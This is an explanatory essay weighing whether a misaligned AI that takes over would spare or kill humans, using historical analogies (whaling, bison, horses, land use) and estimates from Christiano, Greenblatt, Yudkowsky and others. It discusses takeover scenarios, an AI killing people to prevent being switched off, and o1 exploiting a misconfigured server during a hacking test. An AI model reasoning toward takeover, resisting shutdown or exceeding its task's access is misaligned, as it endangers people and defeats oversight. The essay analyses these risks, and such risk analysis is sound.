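By the 1960s vegetable oils were cheap and the largest whales were scarce, and most countries gave up whaling. An international moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. Marine mammals have recovered moderately in recent decades.

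Marine mammals have lost about 70% of their mass, but only about 2% of their species are on record as extinct. Hunting for profit tends to slow down as animals become rare, because each one costs more to find. An AI that harvested people only for their material would have the same reason to stop before it reached the last of them. Habitat loss doesn't slow in this way, because people can clear land without finding the animals that live on it.

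Hunting can continue until a species is extinct when the survivors are easy to find. Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, lived in shallow water around a few islands in the Bering Sea. Fur hunters killed it for food and had driven it extinct by 1768, 27 years after the naturalist Georg Steller first described it. An AI with cheap drones might find people almost as easily as the hunters found sea cows.

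### Large land animals and forests

Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kg died out. Hunters contributed, but researchers still disagree about how much of the loss was due to changes in climate. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of wild land mammals is now about a seventh of what it once was. The earlier mass is very uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises conservation groups for ignoring this uncertainty.

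The timing suggests that hunting caused the smaller part of the decline in wild land mammals. Our World in Data estimates that they weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago, just before farming spread. Today they weigh about 22 million tonnes, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*. By these figures, about 70% of the loss came after people began to farm, though they also kept hunting.

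The American bison shows how quickly hunting can deplete a species when it is profitable. Tens of millions lived on the Great Plains in 1800, and about a thousand were left by 1889. In the early 1870s tanners learned to turn bison hides into tough leather, which factories used for drive belts. The herds were dense, and new railways ran close to them. Hunters usually took the hide and left the rest to rot. Collectors later gathered the bones and sold them for a few dollars a ton, partly to make fertiliser. So people did harvest the phosphorus in the skeletons, but only after hunters had killed the animals for something else and left the bones behind.

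People still hunt wild animals on a large scale where farmed meat is scarce or unavailable. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people there ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, more than half of an earlier estimate of the total mass of mammals in the region's forests. *Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals* lists 301 land mammal species that hunting for food and medicine threatens with extinction, nearly all in developing countries.

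Kenya banned sport hunting in 1977. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* reports that 18 common wild species in the country's rangelands still declined by an average of 68% between 1977 and 2016, while sheep and goats increased by 76%. Population counts alone can't show that livestock pushed out the wildlife, and poachers were still active. But the decline could have happened even if very few people in Kenya needed the carcasses.

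Forests have lost more living matter than all animals combined. Bar-On and colleagues report that the total mass of plants, now about 450 Gt C, is roughly half what it was before civilisation. In 2018, Karl-Heinz Erb and colleagues attributed 53–58% of the loss to people converting land, mostly from forest to farmland. The remaining 42–47% came from how people use land that is still forest or grassland, including cutting timber and grazing animals.

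People who cut forests down often don't want the wood. Farmers and ranchers who clear tropical forest commonly burn the trees where they fall, because the land is worth more to them than the timber. An AI clearing ground for solar panels would similarly value the land more than the trees on it.

Better substitutes have not reduced the world's demand for wood. Coal replaced charcoal in most ironworks long ago, but the timber harvest grew by 45% between 1970 and 2017, according to Global Agriculture. Wood remains a good building material, and large amounts of it grow where trucks can reach.

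Whales, bison and forests each held a lot of what people wanted in one place, were cheap to reach, and had no cheaper substitute. Human bodies are a poor source of elements or fuel by all three measures. Even when an animal's body is valuable, people who want a steady supply usually end up farming the animal. Wild animals' share of all mammal mass fell from about half in 1850 to about 5% in 2020, according to Nautilus (2025), and livestock account for much of the change.

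### Horses

People who write about AI risk often compare humans with horses, which lost their jobs to machines. American farmers had about 26 million horses and mules at the peak around 1918. Census figures show what happened as tractors arrived:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24 million | 1,000 |
| 1920 | 25 million | 246,000 |
| 1930 | 19 million | 920,000 |
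| 1940 | 14 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Cities lost their horses earlier, as electric trams, cars and trucks took over.

Horse numbers fell mostly because farmers bred fewer of them. A horse lives for 20 to 25 years, so if every farmer had stopped breeding in 1920, nearly all the horses would have died of old age by 1945. The actual decline took longer, so it didn't require killing large numbers of healthy young animals, and many horses worked until they were old.

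Other horses were slaughtered. Buyers had long bought dead and worn-out horses for hides, glue and fertiliser. In the early 1920s a company in Rockford, Illinois, began selling canned horse meat as dog food under the name Ken-L Ration, and by the mid-1930s it was reportedly killing about 50,000 horses a year. Packers also exported horse meat to Europe.

The value of horse carcasses did not start the decline in horse numbers, because the canneries grew only after tractors and trucks had made horses cheap. In the 1910s a farm horse sold for around $100 because of the work it could do, more than any meat packer would pay. Range horses in the West were an exception. Nobody was working them, and they often sold for only a few dollars a head, so demand for meat did help clear them from the land. The US government protected wild horses by law in 1971.

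A horse's feed mattered much more to farmers than its meat. Around 1915, American horses and mules ate the produce of about 35 million hectares, roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland and about 1.4 hectares per animal. At the maize yields of the time, 1.4 hectares would produce as much food energy in under two months as a horse's whole body contained. A farmer who replaced a horse with a tractor could use that land to grow crops for sale every year afterwards.

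Horse numbers fell because owners stopped finding it worthwhile to feed them. The danger people face from losing farmland is more like this than like being harvested. But horses never owned the fields that fed them, whereas people now own nearly all the world's farmland, so an AI would have to buy the land, take it, or outlast the governments that protect it.

The United States now has between six and seven million horses, more than twice as many as in 1960. People keep most of them for riding, racing or company.

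### The share of plant growth that people take

Ecologists use the *human appropriation of net primary production*, or HANPP, to measure how much plant growth people make unavailable to other species. Net primary production is the plant matter that grows each year, minus what plants burn to stay alive. HANPP is the amount that would grow on land if people had never used it, minus the amount that now grows and remains for other species. It counts both what people harvest and the growth they prevent, for example by replacing a meadow with a road.

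Helmut Haberl and colleagues estimated in 2007 that people harvested, burned or prevented about 24% of potential plant growth on land in 2000, or 15.6 billion tonnes of carbon. Harvested crops, wood and grazed grass made up 53% of this total, lower plant growth on land that people had altered made up 40%, and fires that people caused made up the rest. Older estimates were higher, reaching nearly 40% in a 1986 study by Peter Vitousek and colleagues, mainly because they counted all plant growth on land that people dominate.

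At 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, the 15.6 Gt C of plant growth that other species lose each year would hold about 590 EJ. People eat about 25 EJ of food a year, so other species lose more than 20 joules of plant growth for every joule people eat. Livestock, timber and poor yields account for most of the difference.

Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people's share of plant growth had risen from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. In the same period the population quadrupled and the world economy grew 17-fold. The share rose far more slowly than wealth because farmers had learned to grow much more on each hectare. The team estimated that the share could reach 44% by 2050 if people used large amounts of plants for energy.

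An AI's economy might likewise grow much faster than its use of land. But people have kept taking more in total, and they doubled their share within a century despite all their improvements.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People are animals, so other organisms contain almost exactly what they need. People eat meat and grain, wear leather and wool, and until recently could not make oils or fibres without living things. These needs explain much of the harvesting in the historical record. An AI would not have them, so in this respect the record probably exaggerates how much an AI would want bodies.

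People also have reasons to protect nature because they depend on it. WWF estimates that about half of the world's economic output, some $58 trillion in 2023, comes from work that depends on nature in some way. Farmers need soil microbes and pollinating insects, and cities need clean water from the hills around them. These needs have restrained people only partly, and many of the losses happened anyway. An AI that ran on electricity would lack even that restraint, because it wouldn't need the food that insects help produce. The human record may therefore understate the danger of habitat loss from such an AI.

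Some people also care about animals for their own sake, which is partly why there is a moratorium on commercial whaling and why some owners retire old horses to paddocks. An AI indifferent to people would not protect them in this way.

People are also unlike most of the species they displaced because they can own land, make agreements and fight back with weapons. These abilities could protect them from an AI that is only somewhat stronger, but they could also give it a reason to kill people that has nothing to do with food or land, as farmers had for killing wolves. By the 1930s hunters and trappers had removed wolves from nearly all of the United States outside Alaska, mostly without wanting the carcasses.

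People have usually displaced animals slowly enough for some to adapt. Foxes and pigeons moved into cities. Kenya's wildlife declined by about 1.7% of its original number a year. If an AI's solar farms doubled in area every year, people would have much less time to find somewhere else to live.

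## What it would cost to leave humans alive

People would not be safe from an indifferent AI just because their bodies are a poor source of matter and energy. Burning every human body would put the AI's industrial growth only about half a day ahead, but an AI that gives no weight to human lives would have no reason to forgo that gain.

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us* (2023) that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so harvesting the biosphere is worthwhile if it holds more energy than it takes to extract.

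Forests would supply far more energy than it takes to harvest them, since felling, trucking and drying the wood uses less than a fifth of its energy. Human bodies would supply a net gain only if the AI could collect them using little energy. The average body holds about 465 MJ, and drying it would take about 80 MJ. A power station could turn the rest into about 43 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth $1.30 at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. An electric van can drive roughly 140 km on that much, so an AI that sent one 100 km to fetch a single person would lose energy on the round trip.

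The same reasoning applies to everything people need to stay alive. To spare them, an AI has to leave them some farmland, sunlight and a bearable temperature. It could otherwise use the land and sunlight for solar panels, and it could run more reactors if it didn't have to keep the planet cool. An AI with limited attention might pass up the smallest gains, which could save people from being harvested for $1.30 each. This would be unlikely to save their fields, because panels on the wheat field that feeds one person would earn about $2,000 a year at the same price.

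### Why the size of the Sun does not protect the Earth

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that an AI would not leave the Earth alone just because the Earth is a tiny share of the resources available to it. The essay responds to effective accelerationists, people who want AI development to go as fast as possible, some of whom say that the solar system is big enough for everyone. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky, so it receives about that share of the sunlight. The same share of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, owned at the time is $77, and Arnault doesn't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford to.

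That share is a minimum. If the swarm were at half the Earth's distance from the Sun, a gap in it would have to let through about 12,000 times as much light as the Earth receives. Arnault's bill would then be about $900,000, unless collectors farther out caught the light that missed the Earth.

People might hope to trade with the AI for the sunlight they need. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food, but Freedonia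 works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

The law of comparative advantage assumes that the Sylvanians go on living where they are, so it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading with them than by taking their land. Farm horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but their work was worth less than their feed. A similar comparison would apply to people. The 540 square metres of land that grow enough wheat to feed one person could instead produce about 68,000 kilowatt-hours of solar electricity a year, while a manual labourer does about 200 kilowatt-hours of physical work in that time. The person would have to make up the difference by thinking, and an AI far more capable than people could presumably use the electricity to do better thinking. Soares expects such an AI to take people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, though it could build the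 partner just as well from rock.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight, since one content with a few gigawatts would leave plenty. He expects companies to build persistent AIs, because persistence at hard problems makes an AI profitable. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to steal a hidden text from a server in a 2024 test of hacking skills. The server failed to start, so o1 scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface and used it to launch a new copy of the server that printed the text. This shows that training can make an AI very persistent, but o1's task had a clear end, so the example is weak evidence that an AI would want a star's whole output.

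Several readers objected to the choice of Arnault because he does give money away. One put his gifts at around $100 million, about 0.06% of his wealth, which is over a million times the share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth. An AI as generous as Arnault might therefore spare the Earth. Yudkowsky's narrower point was that Arnault's wealth lets him make a gift but doesn't make him want to. Another reader asked why an AI would choose humanity from among countless possible recipients, including all the AI models that came before it.

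### What a month's delay costs

Christiano, replying to Soares, agreed that an AI might kill billions of people, but he thought the argument needed numbers. He estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. Most of the gain comes from growing faster. An industry that grows as fast as it can will wreck the conditions people need, so keeping the Earth livable means growing more slowly for a while. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. If AI technology advanced as fast as people at MIRI expect, he thought it would be hours or days.

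He called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error beside this delay. That is too strong for an industry that relied on today's solar panels, because it might save weeks or even months by burning all living things. But a patient AI would lose very little in the long run by waiting even several months.

The cost of delay comes from the expansion of the universe, which keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at "about one part in five billion" a year. His figure follows from a short calculation:

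- A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away.
- A probe that left a year later could reach about one light year less far.
- Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the year's delay loses 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of the reachable universe, or one part in 5.5 billion.
- A month's delay loses a twelfth of that, or one part in 66 billion.

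This is within Christiano's range. A ten-month delay, the most generous estimate of the time that harvesting the whole biosphere could save, would mean losing one part in 6.6 billion. The loss is larger in absolute terms, because about three galaxies become unreachable each year. A month's delay therefore means losing a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars.

The length of the delay depends on how much the AI tries to save. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving the Earth undamaged and doing more of the growing in space would probably delay it by less than a year, and by at most about three. *Uploading* people, which means scanning their brains and running their minds as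 software, would use the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks it might take about a trillionth of what the AI has.

Leaving people their farmland would delay an optimizer only slightly. An industry that doubled every year and covered all other land with solar panels would be about ten weeks behind one that took the farmland too. At the 16-day doubling time of Binder's lightest solar power system, the delay would be three days.

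Sheltering people could set an AI back even less. Greenblatt imagines an AI that grows at full speed until it can build shelters, pauses while people move in, and then resumes growing, perhaps even boiling the oceans outside. If machines could turn a tenth of their electricity into food, feeding everyone would take about 8,300 gigawatts. That is less than half of the world's present energy use, and about one part in 720 of what solar panels on all the world's land could deliver. An industry that doubled every year would lose about 18 hours of growth by giving up that power. Moving everyone would take longer. Today's airlines would need about 20 months to carry each person once, though shelters near cities would greatly shorten the move.

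### From a small cost to half of humanity

Because sparing people would take so few resources, Christiano concluded that even a slight preference about their fate would outweigh what an AI would give up by sparing them. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and he pointed out that most societies would pay far more than that to preserve landscapes, help strangers or honour gods that other people worship. A slight preference could also count against sparing people, if an AI wanted them gone or had some other plan for the Earth.

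Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized nearly all power, about 50% of people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. By misaligned AIs he means ones that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions. The deaths are among people alive at the time of the takeover, and include anyone an AI drastically alters or uploads in a way that the person would regard as death. Extinction means that nobody is left within 300 years.

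Industrial expansion is the largest part of both numbers. He builds up its share as follows:

- He gives 85% odds that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive.
- He gives 20% odds that a small motive would fail to save them, because the AIs were impatient, racing one another or careless. He lowers this to about 15%, since some AIs would care much more.
- Multiplying 85% by 85% gives about 72%, which leaves 28% for cases in which the motive is missing or fails.
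- Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he ends with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people. In 15 of those 25 percentage points, it kills everyone.

He estimates that expansion would kill about 30% of people on average. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, cases in which most people die contribute 7, and smaller disasters contribute about 7 more. He then adds two other causes of death.

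| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion leaves survivors | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion leaves survivors |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

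Industrial expansion therefore accounts for about 60% of the extinction risk. Its share of the average death toll is a little lower than the 30 points suggest, because the takeover would already have killed some of the people who would otherwise die in the expansion. Greenblatt lists several ways in which expansion could kill, including boiling the oceans, taking the biosphere apart for energy and material, and killing people who get slightly in the way. He doesn't say how many people would die from harvesting, but human bodies yield so little that the number would probably be very small.

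The result depends on the 85% probability, which nobody can measure. One reader who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument put the chance that an AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15%. If that figure replaces the 85%, the chance that expansion would kill a large fraction of people is about 90%.

### Whether slight caring would be enough

Greenblatt's 85% estimate combines two possible motives. An AI might care about people itself, which he thinks is about as likely as not, or others who care about people, such as aliens it meets later, might compensate it for keeping humans alive. He also includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties that can never communicate each keep their side of a bargain because they can predict what the other will do. He guesses that compensation makes up 60% of his case.

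Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that either motive is likely just because keeping people alive would take few resources. Keeping 41 stones in the house would take almost no effort, they write in If Anyone Builds It, yet hardly anyone does it, and few people put out sugar for the nearest anthill. An AI would use 800 gigawatts to keep people alive only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with the power. Soares thinks making an AI care about people a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

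Christiano bases his optimism on humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. They use more than a millionth of their resources to help weaker creatures, although evolution did not specifically select for this. Yudkowsky attributes it to accidents of human history, such as living among allies and relying on empathy to predict what others will do. Christiano answers that having so many independent causes suggests kindness is common, since other minds would have causes of their own. AI companies also train their models on human writing and reward them for pleasing people.

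He found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to reason their way around it, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. Continued training would gradually reduce an AI's kindness only if being kind made it perform worse in training.

An AI that cared about people might still not keep the people who now exist alive and well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's other preferences would distort a small preference for human welfare. Just as people who love nature might still want to edit out mosquitoes that kill children, an AI that liked humans might keep an edited version of them. It might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or it might count every animal as a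 person and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations of the many ways to care a little, few of which they think would go well for people.

In reply to a similar argument from Soares, Christiano said that most people who tried to help weaker creatures, and found that the creatures hated the help, would stop and try something else. An AI could do the same by asking people. After the exchange, Soares still thought that people would probably die, but he was slightly more willing to believe that an AI might keep them around and change them to suit itself.

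Another objection is that an AI could place some value on humanity and still spend nothing on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, instead of spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that valued humanity at a little less than a galaxy would give it nothing, however many galaxies the AI had. Greenblatt answers that he means a stronger kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to set aside a billionth of whatever it has. He adds that even people who try to maximise total welfare would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy. His position therefore requires the AI to have something like a scruple about killing, since an AI that cared only about how matter ended up would take the galaxy.

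*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* illustrates what success might look like on this view by comparing the AIs with humans who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not let the octopuses die out if saving them took few resources and was completely safe, but they might not give them much of the planet. The essay forecasts that humanity will likewise live comfortably on a tiny share of the universe, with no chance of ever getting more.

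Levin, a commentator on AI who replied to Greenblatt, thinks he gives too much weight to outcomes in which a large share of people die and the rest survive. Levin's own estimates for superintelligence, with or without a takeover, are:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 8% |
| Everyone dies, or a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

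Levin's expected death toll after a takeover is about 89% of people. The table gives the same figure if its last two rows, which make up 37% of cases, are the takeovers and about half of people die in the middle row.

Levin argues that people would fight back while the oceans boiled, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to kill the rest of them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

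The comparison with airliners is loose, because large disasters sometimes kill a middling share of a population. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, and Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Rapid industrial growth is a better reason to expect few outcomes in which only part of humanity dies. If waste heat from industry doubled every year, it would take about two years to go from a level that endangers billions to one that makes large parts of the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that wanted survivors would have to stop the growth or shelter people in that time, while an indifferent one would let the heating continue.

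### When sparing people costs more

All of these small fractions depend on the AI being patient. An impatient AI *discounts* the future, meaning that it values a resource less the longer it has to wait for it. A month's delay therefore lowers the value of everything the AI hopes to gain, by an amount that depends much more on its discount rate than on the expansion of the universe.

| How the AI values the future | Cost of a month's delay |
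|---|---|
| Counts only what it can eventually reach | 1 part in 66 billion |
| Discounts by one millionth a year | 1 part in 12 million |
| Discounts by 1% a year | 1 part in 1,200 |
| Discounts by 10% a year | 1 part in 120 |
| Halves the value of a resource for each year of waiting | 1 part in 18 |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, lower than governments usually use to plan railways, an AI loses 55 million times as much from a month's delay as the patient AI does. Even an AI that discounted by a millionth a year would lose thousands of times more than the patient one. A motive just strong enough to make the AI give up a billionth of its resources would be enough to spare humans only in the top row. So Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates hold only for an AI that cares about the distant future almost as much as about the next year.

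A delay also matters more to an AI with a fixed deadline. If an AI's industry doubles once a year and the AI cares only about how large the industry is on a certain date, a month's delay leaves it about 6% smaller. If it doubles every month, the delay leaves it half as large. Forethought thinks the amount of physical work machines can do might eventually double in days or weeks. At one doubling a week, a month's delay would leave the industry about 95% smaller.

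Greenblatt notes that impatience partly remedies the problem, because an impatient AI has less to gain from taking over. Much of what it wants would lose its value before the takeover was complete. It would also be more willing to accept a deal with people instead.

### Rivals

Competition with other AIs can give even a patient AI a reason to hurry. An AI that grew a few days faster than its rivals could end up with a much larger share of resources in the long run, even though the total would hardly change if all of them grew that much faster. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover, more likely than an AI killing people for resources because it doesn't care about them at all.

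How much a lead is worth depends on how resources in space are divided. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* treats as a key uncertainty whether a country with 60% of the world's output could grab over 90% of the solar system's resources. If it could, an AI that paused for a month to protect people might lose nearly everything to rivals. If rivals instead kept shares in proportion to their size, the pause would leave an industry that doubled every year about 6% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

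If every rival paused for the same month, none would fall behind, and the loss would return to one part in 66 billion. Each AI would have to trust the others to pause, or be able to check that they had. AIs that could read one another's code might manage that more easily than countries do, but AIs in a hurry might not.

Competition over many generations might also remove AIs' caring about people, because AIs that spent resources on people could lose ground to AIs that spent everything on growth. *Shouldn’t we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?* includes the reply that a sufficiently patient AI needn't lose its other values, because it can put everything into competition first and pursue them later. The sooner such patient AIs appear, the less competition would erode their small amounts of caring.

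People alive today would not survive until a patient AI had won its race, though. An AI could store brain scans or human DNA and rebuild humanity afterwards, which would delay it very little, but most people would say the original population had died.

### An AI that is still weak

An AI just starting to expand has more reason to consider the resources needed to keep people alive than it would later, because each delayed machine also delays the machines it would have built. Supporting people would also be hardest then. Feeding everyone in shelters would take more than 40% of the energy the world now uses, but only a tiny share of the energy produced by an industry that had filled the land with solar panels. Leaving people on their own farms would take fewer resources at this stage, and an early industry needs so little land that it would not have to take their fields.

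A weak AI might also need people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and overwhelming strength don't guarantee catastrophe. It considers four situations, each worse for humanity than the last. In the first, people can punish the AI. In the second, the AI is too strong to punish but competes with rivals for what people produce. In the third, it has no rivals. In the fourth, a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future. Rivalry could help people in the second situation, because a rival that treated them better might attract their work. It stops helping once robots can do that work and the AIs compete for land and energy instead of human labour.

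Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, since they would find it harder to win without mass killing, although sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a while. An AI might also kill people to stop them from switching it off or building a rival, whether or not it had a use for their atoms.

The most dangerous period might therefore come after robots have replaced human workers but before the AI is secure. The AI would no longer need people's labour, but people could still threaten it, and its industry would be growing so fast that each month of delay would set it back a lot.
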